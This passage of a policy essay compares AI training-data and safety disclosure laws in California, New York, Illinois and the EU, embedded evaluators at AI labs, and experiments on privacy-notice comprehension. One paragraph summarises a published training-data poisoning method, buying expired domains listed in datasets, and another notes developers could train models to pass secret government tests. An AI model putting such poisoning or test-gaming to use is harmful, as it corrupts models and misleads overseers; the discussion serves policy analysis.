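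Consumers cannot sue under US federal labelling law, though competitors can sue over deceptive claims. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola, but a jury found for Coca-Cola two years later, so Shen and colleagues are too generous in calling the suit a success. Stricter enforcement is possible. Mexico's consumer agency, for example, has withdrawn thousands of products with faulty labels.

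Food labels are easier to check than AI developers' disclosures. Anyone can buy a tin of soup and have a laboratory measure the vitamins, but nobody outside the company can measure what went into a model.

Labels can also change behaviour for the worse. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, some food companies added sesame to their products and listed it, because that was easier than guaranteeing its absence. Similarly, a developer can write that its data "may include" personal information, which protects it from accusations of hiding anything but gives it no reason to remove the information.

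Even a perfect label helps only buyers who have a choice. Developers train most leading models on as much of the internet as they can collect, so a customer who objects has almost no alternative. Shen and colleagues therefore want the information to serve journalists, academics and campaign groups, who can put pressure on a company directly.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI released to Californians since January 2022. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it was expected to help people make informed choices between products. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the 12 topics that a developer must cover on its website, including the sources or owners of its datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted work or personal information.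 The law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define the term.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in about 270 words. It appears below beside Anthropic's statement, as Goodwin and Johnston quote and describe it in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
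| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Public web pages from its own crawler, third parties, data labellers, users, synthetic data |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Includes data that "may be protected by copyright" | "May include" material that others hold rights in |
| Personal information | "May include" it, with steps to reduce it | Present "incidentally" in text from the internet |
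| When collected | Since about 2018, and continuing | Varies by model, with a reference to the system cards |
| First used | 2021 | No date |

Anthropic's statement is longer and explains more, but OpenAI is more specific about dates and probably about size. Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion tokens, so Johnston is right that "billions" is a poor guide to the scale of Anthropic's data. He also found no collection dates in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest public model. OpenAI's date of 2021 is odd too, because it released GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI presumably counted only data for the systems the law covers, but it doesn't say so.

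Neither company names a dataset. Anthropic refers to "opted-in" user contributions, although its privacy policy permits training unless the user opts out. Johnston notes that Anthropic's statement also omits its project to buy and scan printed books, unless the company counts those as data from third parties. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Those books belong in the statement if Anthropic trained a released model on them, but readers can't tell from the statement whether it did. The plaintiffs' lawyers learned far more about Anthropic's data through the lawsuit than Californians have from the disclosure law.

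### Why California would struggle to enforce it

California's law names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. In the European Union, the maximum fine for a developer of a general-purpose model is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could face a fine of 300 million. California would need to prove well over 100,000 violations to reach the same sum. Its courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person affected by a misleading statement, but none has decided how to count violations when a training data summary is vague.

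The outlook may be a little better than Shen and colleagues suggest, because California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Private citizens can do less than regulators. They can sue only if they lost money because the company failed to disclose something, and they can win only a court order or their money back. An author whose book went into the training data would do better to sue for copyright infringement. Developers have a reason to stay vague, because a candid list of sources would help authors bring these suits, and a copyright settlement can cost far more than a penalty for a poor summary.

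Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law name one responsible agency, fund its work and set penalties that match the scale of the violation. They also want a standard format and a single website for the documents, since companies can otherwise publish them anywhere and in any form.

### Europe's two documents

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI keep a standard Model Documentation Form for each model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and national authorities can request the form. Companies that build the model into their own products can request some of it. The AI Office is entitled to the number of parameters (weights) to two significant figures, while these companies get only a range. The form also covers how the developer obtained its training data and how much computing power and energy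 it used.

The form is specific, but the public sees it only if the developer chooses to publish it. Like the minimum list in the AI Act, it has no line for error rates. Developers of the most capable models send the AI Office a separate report on severe risks.

The other document, a summary of the training data, is public. The Commission's template asks for the size of the data, the large public datasets, the use of customers' data, and the websites that supplied the most content. Developers report the size in wide bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model could be trained on 10,000 times as much text as another in the same band.

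*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) assessed the first five summaries. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project behind the Apertus model, while Microsoft's for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one, although the duty had applied since August 2025. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can do this, rich companies can too. That is a fair point about effort, but open-source projects already publish most of their data and have much less to protect.

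Google has since published its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 2 July, about seven months after the Gemini 3 Pro models it covers went on sale. Under the template, a large developer should list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content, but Google names none. It describes them as "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors", and gives almost the same answer when asked to list large public datasets. Google does confirm that it trains AI models on customers' chats with the Gemini app.

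Google filled in a detailed template with the same kind of answers that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to California's open-ended questions. A template makes omissions easier to spot, but someone still has to reject poor answers. The European Commission has been able to do that since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to fine developers and restrict their models, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

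### American laws on severe risks

Three American states have passed laws aimed at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The table compares the California and New York laws with the other documents. The New York details come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

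| Document | Who sees it | How specific it must be | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Authorities on request, and in part companies building on the model | Exact on some points, such as size | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU training-data summary | Everyone | A template with size bands and named sources | The same |
| AB 2013 statement | Everyone | A "high-level summary" of 12 topics | Probably $2,500 per violation |
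| SB 53 safety framework and release report | Everyone, with redactions | The developer sets its own risk thresholds and describes its tests | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 incident report | The state's emergency office, within 15 days | The facts of one incident | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE safety framework and incident report | The public sees the framework, and the state receives the incident report within 72 hours | Much as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

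The Californian law mainly covers catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply without publishing how often its model gets tax questions wrong.

One provision of California's SB 53 covers ordinary use by requiring developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses when they release it. The law doesn't say how precise the description must be, so "for everyday work" might satisfy it. California could make the requirement much more useful by asking developers to specify the intended tasks and users, as medical device regulators do.

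Under SB 53 the state can also penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework. This gives companies some reason to follow their frameworks but also, as in the American privacy cases, a reason to keep their promises vague.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much an audit achieves will depend on how specific the company's written commitments are. As a hypothetical example, if a company promises to "test for dangerous capabilities", an auditor can confirm that it ran some tests. If it promises to delay any model that helps beginners complete more than 5% of a set of hacking exercises, the auditor can repeat the exercises and check whether the model exceeds that threshold.

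### Government tests before release

The US government can also see some models before the public does. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said that this was not a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

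The terms of this framework are not public. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November. Officials could publish their criteria and still keep the test questions secret, which they might have good reason to do, since a developer could train a model to pass them. A planning office publishes the rules that new homes have to meet, so a neighbour can tell what its approval covers. Without published criteria, a hospital that buys a model after government testing cannot tell whether officials checked for problems it cares about, such as false statements in medical notes. If they tested only for hacking and weapons, their approval is no evidence that the notes will be accurate.

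### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers now let outsiders work inside the company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

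OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. A report delayed by three months could describe a model OpenAI has already replaced.

METR's staff are only partly comparable to bank examiners. Examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away, while METR's staff depend on Anthropic's continued agreement. But examiners' findings are normally confidential, so METR can tell the public more. A published report that lists each redaction and its reason would let readers judge how much the company had removed.

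An earlier Anthropic project gave outsiders much less freedom. In spring 2026, outside partners including METR used a company tool to study how people use Claude. Anthropic paid for the research, supplied the sample and reviewed every result before passing it on, partly to protect users' privacy. The sample excluded business customers' data, so the partners could not study how a hospital or bank uses the model.

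The Claude Code users in the project's sample had agreed to let Anthropic use their data "to improve our models". An outside group's study of how usage changed after a model release may serve that purpose, but most of the users probably did not expect it. Regulators who want outsiders to check developers' claims against real conversations will need to make sure that privacy notices mention such research.

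### The case against more detail

Developers mainly object that detailed disclosure would give away trade secrets. xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company, now called SpaceXAI, argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is plausible, since all the large developers can buy similar chips and read the same research, and their choice of data is one of the few things they can keep secret.

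The law firm Goodwin's comparison suggests that the danger has so far been theoretical, because OpenAI and Anthropic complied without revealing a single dataset. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that xAI's property claim depends on whether the law requires it to reveal trade secrets, but adds that the claim is somewhat stronger because the law also covers models released before it passed.

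California argues in court that its law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish. That argument makes it harder to believe that the summaries help anyone choose between products. At a hearing on 18 November, an appeal judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November.

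xAI also argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. The outcome could affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, though lawyers on California's side think it unlikely. Some free-speech advocates support the state, including those behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), who argue that the public needs more information from companies that control so much of it.

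In November the same appeals court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the judges treat AI similarly, a requirement to publish the size of a dataset may be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a requirement to explain how a model might cause a catastrophe.

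The risk of misuse is sometimes a better reason for secrecy than developers' lawyers usually make it sound. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses listed in a public training dataset and replace their contents. Controlling 0.01% of the images in one popular dataset would have cost $60. A developer that published every address it crawls might invite the same attack. Listing only the largest sites, as the European template requires, is much less risky because an attacker can't buy the address of a site like Wikipedia for a few dollars.

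Both objections apply mainly to publication. A regulator can receive the number of parameters, the list of domains or a description of a weakness in confidence, as the EU's AI Office can. Someone could still steal or leak what the regulator holds, and that risk grows as it collects more. The regulator can reduce the risk by inspecting sensitive data on the company's own computers, as some American courts have let copyright holders do.

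The burden of paperwork is a stronger objection. AB 2013 has no minimum company size, so a small firm that adapts another company's model for public use may have to publish a statement too. Shen and colleagues warn that pursuing missing documents can also divert enforcement staff from policing more harmful conduct. If California's attorney general spent a year making Anthropic add a date to its statement, the user with the tax letter would still not know whether the company had trained on that letter.

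## Ways to convey detail without tiring the reader

A regulator can spend days reading a developer's documents, but the user with the tax letter will probably spend seconds. A company that wants her informed consent has to fit the important facts into that time or persuade her to read for longer. Researchers have tried slides, icons, summaries, short videos and quizzes. Some of these help, but several legal scholars think the law should depend less on what users understand.

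### A quiz before the consent button

European law requires a company to prove that a person consented, but not that she understood. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) propose a standard called demonstrably informed consent, under which whoever writes the terms and designs the screen would also need reliable evidence that the person understood the consequential terms. They consider this affordable because companies already use similar methods in online ethics courses for their staff.

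Both researchers also worked on an experiment that tests the idea. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 American parents of children aged three to eight to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app called KidsZone. Every parent had to scroll to the end of the same privacy policy, which has about 1,100 words and takes more than four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of six designs.

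The parents then answered six multiple-choice questions without looking back at the policy. They needed at least 80%, or five right answers, to pass. For three of the designs, parents who failed learned which answers were wrong, reviewed the material and took the same quiz again. If they failed twice, they could not consent. For the remaining designs, parents took the quiz once and could consent whatever they scored.

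| Design | Median time on the policy | Passed first time | Passed by the second attempt | Found the time a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 seconds | 17.4% | No second attempt | 17.4% |
| Key passages highlighted | 8 seconds | 19.1% | No second attempt | 19.1% |
| Highlighting plus plain-language notes | 39 seconds | 20.8% | 35.4% | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then seven illustrated slides on the key terms | 70 seconds, slides included | 41.7% | 54.2% | 31.2% |
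| Highlighting, split over six pages | 55 seconds | 30.6% | No second attempt | 24.5% |
| Highlighting plus notes, split over six pages | 51 seconds | 14.5% | 43.6% | 43.6% |

Each slide, and each page of the split versions, stayed on the screen for at least five seconds.

Where parents could consent regardless of their quiz result, 107 of the 110 who failed consented (97.3%), as did 31 of the 32 who passed (96.9%). A company looking at its records would see the same consent click from both groups.

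The differences between the designs are less certain than the table suggests. Average scores ranged from 52% to 63%, and chance alone would produce differences that large about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). Pass rates differed significantly overall (p = 0.015), but when the researchers compared the designs in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons, the only significant difference was that parents who saw the slides passed more often than those who saw the split pages with notes (p = 0.03). No design did significantly better than plain text, even though the pass rate with slides was more than twice as high. With at most 55 parents per design, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

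Spending more time did not reliably improve understanding either. Parents spent significantly longer on the more elaborate designs, but those who got both notes and split pages took five times as long as the plain-text group and did no better on the first attempt. The slides may have worked best because parents saw the key terms twice, but the design also added pictures and simpler language, and the researchers could not separate these effects.

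Of the 113 parents who retook the quiz, 75 raised their score, perhaps partly because they had already seen the questions, but only 29 reached the threshold. That left 84 of the 151 parents in those groups, more than half, unable to consent.

A company that had to turn away so many willing customers would have a strong incentive to write easier questions. The hardest question in the experiment was about how KidsZone settles disputes. The policy sends them to an arbitrator, whose decision is final, so parents give up the chance to go to court. Only 32.4% got this right on the first attempt, and most of those who tried again were still wrong. Arbitration may also be the term a company would least like to ask about. Frischmann and Rajtmajer's standard would need someone other than the company to decide which terms count as consequential.

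Some questions also tested more than consent requires on Millum and Bromwich's account. Many people also got wrong the age below which American law requires a company to ask a parent before collecting her child's data, but a parent can give permission without knowing that age. A company could reasonably test only whether she knows what she is permitting.

The experiment has other limits. The parents were making a hypothetical decision about a fairly ordinary children's app, so even those who understood the policy had little reason to refuse. Of the 1,207 people who started, 914 did not finish. Most left near the beginning, but if some left because the process annoyed them, the burden figures are too low. Parents also overestimated their own understanding. About 85% felt they understood the terms, but only 24% passed the first quiz.

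### Summaries, icons and notes at the right moment

The largest set of comparable tests is six online trials that the Behavioural Insights Team ran for the British government in 2018 with 7,953 people. The main measure in five of the trials was the number of right answers to eight questions, according to the team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019). The percentages of right answers come from its accompanying guide for businesses, *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019).

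| Format | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers on key terms at a shop's checkout | A link to the terms | 58% right instead of 42% |
| Key terms with icons at the checkout | A link to the terms | 57% instead of 42% |
| Full terms in a scrolling box at the checkout | A link to the terms | 54% instead of 42% |
| Short notes that appear as people fill in a form | A summary at the bottom of the page | 46% instead of 42% |
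| A summary with headings that expand when clicked | The same summary, fully visible | No significant change |
| Icons throughout a 1,900-word policy | The same policy without icons | 7.7% fewer right answers |
| Terms cut from 1,440 words to 700 | The full terms | No significant change |
| Shorter words and sentences | The original wording | No significant change |

The formats that did best at the checkout were compared with a link to the terms that few people clicked, so almost any way of putting the facts on the screen was likely to do better. When people had the whole text in front of them, halving its length or simplifying its language made no measurable difference overall. Simpler language did seem to help people with few or no qualifications, who got 16.9% more answers right, but the researchers looked for this effect only after seeing the main results and advise caution.

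Summaries can also mislead. When the team put a seven-point table above a phone company's terms, people answered 7.3% more questions correctly about the points in the table and 6.9% fewer about the rest of the terms. They were also more confident that they understood the terms and trusted the company more. A company that chose the seven points to suit itself could therefore gain trust while its customers learned less about the clauses it left out.

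A clear summary can also put customers off. On a price comparison website, a summary with icons improved understanding but lowered people's trust and their interest in using the site. The researchers suspect one icon, a pound sign, made people realise the company earned money from their data.

Notes shown at the moment of use had a small effect. People who saw a line, while typing their email address, about how the company would use it also did 10% better on questions that the notes did not cover. They were no more likely to open the full policy, so the notes may have made them pay more attention in general.

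People may also read more of a document when they know how long it will take. In another trial, a label saying that a shop's privacy policy took under five minutes to read raised the share of people who opened it from 16% to 33%. Nobody knows whether a label saying 20 minutes, a more realistic figure for a leading chatbot's policy, would attract anyone.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) are much more pessimistic in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*. In a survey about sexual health, they tested well-designed privacy notices and a warning box that listed only the practices people would least expect. The box did not improve understanding or make people more careful about what they disclosed.

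The British trials probably had better results because participants knew they would be asked questions and earned about ten pence for each right answer. These results show how much a format can help someone who is trying to understand. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants had no such reason to try, which made them more like people signing up for a chatbot.

### Cards, videos and assistants

Shorter formats can also help people on whom someone else uses AI. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a card that sets out an AI system's purpose, data, benefits and risks, and tested it on 235 people, including 105 members of the public. Participants read about two supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates, with the card for one and a longer report for the other. The members of the public then wrote to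 the supermarket, either thanking it for the system or asking for the system to be removed, and gave their reasons.

The writers' emails scored an average of 2.92 out of 5 with the card and 1.91 with the report. They also finished faster with the card, in about five and a half minutes instead of six and a half, and 70% preferred it. Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They gave higher scores to emails that covered risks, benefits and safeguards. The card sets these out under headings, so some writers may have gained points by working down it. Working down the card is still useful to a shopper who wants to object to face recognition and needs something specific to write.

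There is less evidence for video notices. Obar and Gelb, researchers at York University in Canada, made four TikTok-style videos about AI and privacy. People in their focus groups preferred live-action clips of under a minute to written policies, and some thought a clip might lead them to read the policy itself. The researchers did not ask what people had understood.

A user can also ask an AI assistant to read the policy for her. Ma and colleagues mention Privacify, a 2024 tool that uses language models to summarise policies. Such a tool's error rate matters most. If a hypothetical assistant answers each question correctly 95% of the time, a user who asks it ten questions has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all the right answers.

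A chatbot that answers questions about a developer's policy is most likely to make mistakes where the policy is vague. If a user asks whether contractors read her chats and the policy doesn't mention contractors, the chatbot should say that the policy doesn't specify. A model that tends to guess, as some leading ones do on general knowledge, may instead give her a confident yes or no, though access to the policy's text may help. A developer could cheaply measure how often this happens by asking its chatbot 1,000 questions about the policy, then publish the results.

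A chatbot that explains its developer's terms also creates a legal risk. If it tells a user that nobody reads her chats, she may cite that answer as a disclosure, as the Chrome users cited Google's notice. The developer would presumably reply that, under its terms, she relies on the chatbot's answers at her own risk.

### One notice in three layers

The hypothetical chatbot company can use these results to write different parts of its fourth notice for different readers. In this version, training is off until the user turns it on.

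| Layer | When she sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines | At sign-up, on the screen itself | "If you turn training on, your chats and files help build our AI models, and we can't remove them from a model later." "Whether or not you do, staff and contractors read some chats. Software removes names first but misses some." "We keep chats for three years and don't use them for advertising." |
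| A prompt | When she first uploads a file with training turned on | "You turned training on. Should it include this letter?" The buttons "Include it" and "Leave it out" are the same size |
| A full document | At any time, through a link | The contractors' names, the share of chats that people read, how often the software misses a name, exceptions to the three-year limit, the method and results of the leak test, the auditor's reports and a dated list of changes |

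The three lines have 53 words and take about 13 seconds to read, only slightly longer than the median parent spent on KidsZone's plain text. All three are visible without a click, because the expandable summary in the British trials did no better than an ordinary one. The company still has to choose which facts to include. It could ask a few hundred users which facts would change their minds, then check that none of the important ones appear only in the full document.

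The prompt reaches the user while she can still keep the letter out of training. The company should use such prompts rarely, because if it asked about every upload, she would probably start approving without reading, as the testers of Claude Code did. One prompt for the first file, and one whenever the company wants to use chats for a new purpose, would be enough. If it decided to use people's chats to choose advertisements, for example, it could ask "May we use your chats to choose the advertisements you see? We have never done this before" and treat no answer as a no.

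The full document is for people who want to check the company's claims. An expert would know that four leaks in 100,000 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about one to ten in 100,000. She would want to see the testers' prompts, since cleverer ones might have caused more leaks. She would also check that the layers agree. If the full document allowed the company to share chats with advertisers, the third line at sign-up would be false, and more people would have read that line than the full document.

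The company could test the three lines by quizzing 1,000 new users chosen at random, which would show, to within about three percentage points, what share of new users understood the notice. Quizzing all of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, at 100 seconds each, would take 25 million hours. A sample would not satisfy Frischmann and Rajtmajer, whose standard requires evidence about each person, but it would give a regulator a figure to compare between companies. A company that reported that only 35% of users understood its notice would also have a reason to rewrite it.

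### Giving consent less weight

Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that consent to the use of personal data is nearly always partly a fiction, in both Europe and the United States. He thinks better notices cannot fix this, because thousands of organisations ask for consent and even experts cannot fully predict what algorithms will do with the data.

Solove would keep consent but make it weaker. What he calls murky consent would give a company only a limited licence to use data, which regulators could declare invalid. The company would also owe people four duties. It would have to ask for consent in a way that suits the risk, with an opt-out for trivial uses, an opt-in for riskier ones and a warning that slows people down for the most dangerous. It could not go beyond what people reasonably expect, expose them or society to unreasonable risk, or, under a duty of loyalty, put its own interests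 before theirs.

A clear notice might not be enough. Corren (2023) argues in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that asking for consent moves work and blame from companies to individuals, who have to gather the information, make the decision and live with the result. If the user with the tax letter misses a setting, the company can say it told her.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that mandatory disclosure has failed, doubt that people want the work of deciding at all. Solove quotes them as calling people "loosely and broadly, decision averse". He agrees that many would rather not decide, but he doesn't think this shows indifference, since people often avoid thinking about things that matter to them.

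Many reformers would start with opt-in defaults. European law has moved furthest in that direction. In July 2023 the EU's highest court ruled against Meta in a case about making people accept extensive data use in order to use a social network. According to *Consent as Friction* (Guggenberger, 2024), the leading platforms must now either give up personalised advertising or get informed consent for it. Since few people change a default, an opt-in rule can come close to a ban in practice, as the Twitch executive predicted for AI training.

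Solove argues that supporters of opt-in often overlook a drawback. A company with a record of millions of clicks on "accept" may feel entitled to do more with the data than one that relies on silence and knows its position is weak. He therefore considers an opt-in that people click without thinking worse than admitting that nobody really agreed. That seems right about cookie banners, but it is less convincing for a single, plain question about training on chats, which a person could answer in a few seconds.

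A duty of loyalty protects even people who read nothing. A chatbot company bound by one could not use a person's chats about her debts to steer her towards an expensive loan, whatever she had agreed to. The duty is harder to apply to training. Training on her tax letter may improve answers for everyone, including her, but it also exposes her to a small chance of a leak, and a duty to serve "her interests" doesn't settle which matters more. Courts would have to work that out case by case, and until they did, companies would have a standard about as vague as "improving our services". Written examples from a regulator would make the standard clearer, just as examples make a notice clearer.

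### Bans, and the case for keeping notices

The most direct way to replace consent is to forbid certain uses. Solove rejects this as a general approach, although he accepts that the law sometimes has to ban dangerous products. Some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services, or want an app to track their location. He argues that if the law overrode every choice made with poor information or under pressure, people would have hardly any choices left. Regulators would also have to write rules for countless situations that keep changing.

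A decade earlier, Calo's *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012) had defended notices on similar grounds. Bans can block useful services along with harmful ones. A ban on storing search queries, for instance, might prevent research that depends on long-term search trends. People also want different amounts of privacy, so any single rule would suit some badly. Calo accepts that written policies have failed but thinks critics gave up before anyone had tried the alternatives.

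Calo's alternative is "visceral" notice, which informs people through their experience of a product instead of through words or symbols. A phone camera can make a shutter sound so that people nearby know someone is taking a picture. A website can look more formal where it collects personal information, since formality makes people more guarded. A company can show a customer what it has done with her data instead of describing its practices. Calo suggests that people may not tune out such experiences as quickly as repeated messages.

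These ideas suit AI products well. An AI note-taker could show a red light while it records, which would have alerted Jose Saucedo to a recording he says he learned about only from his medical notes. A chatbot could show a user one of her own chats as a contractor would see it, with her name removed but her street still visible. She would probably learn more from this than from the sentence "Software removes names first but misses some".

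However, a red light does not tell the patient who keeps the recording or for how long. Visceral notice is good at alerting people to a practice but poor at conveying its terms, so it would have to accompany the three lines, not replace them. Calo recommends more research rather than a particular solution, and the later format trials hardly tested his idea because they mostly rearranged words and pictures.

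Frischmann and Rajtmajer object that scholars who would abandon consent, or tolerate it as murky, have not properly considered ways to make it work. Their experiment only partly supports this, since more than half of the parents who had two attempts still failed. But it does suggest that a company can find out who has understood, a step Solove's proposal largely leaves out.

That information could help answer the objection that bans override people's choices. In the KidsZone experiment, nearly everyone who passed the quiz and was free to choose said yes, so a ban on the app's practices would have overridden almost all of their choices. If a regulator tested another use, such as selling transcripts of chats about health, and found that only two in 32 of those who understood it agreed, a ban would override few informed choices and protect everyone who agrees without reading. The test would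 need a sample larger than 32 and a real decision instead of an imaginary one. A ban would also protect people who were never asked to agree, such as a sister whose illness a user describes in a chat, without overriding any choice of theirs.
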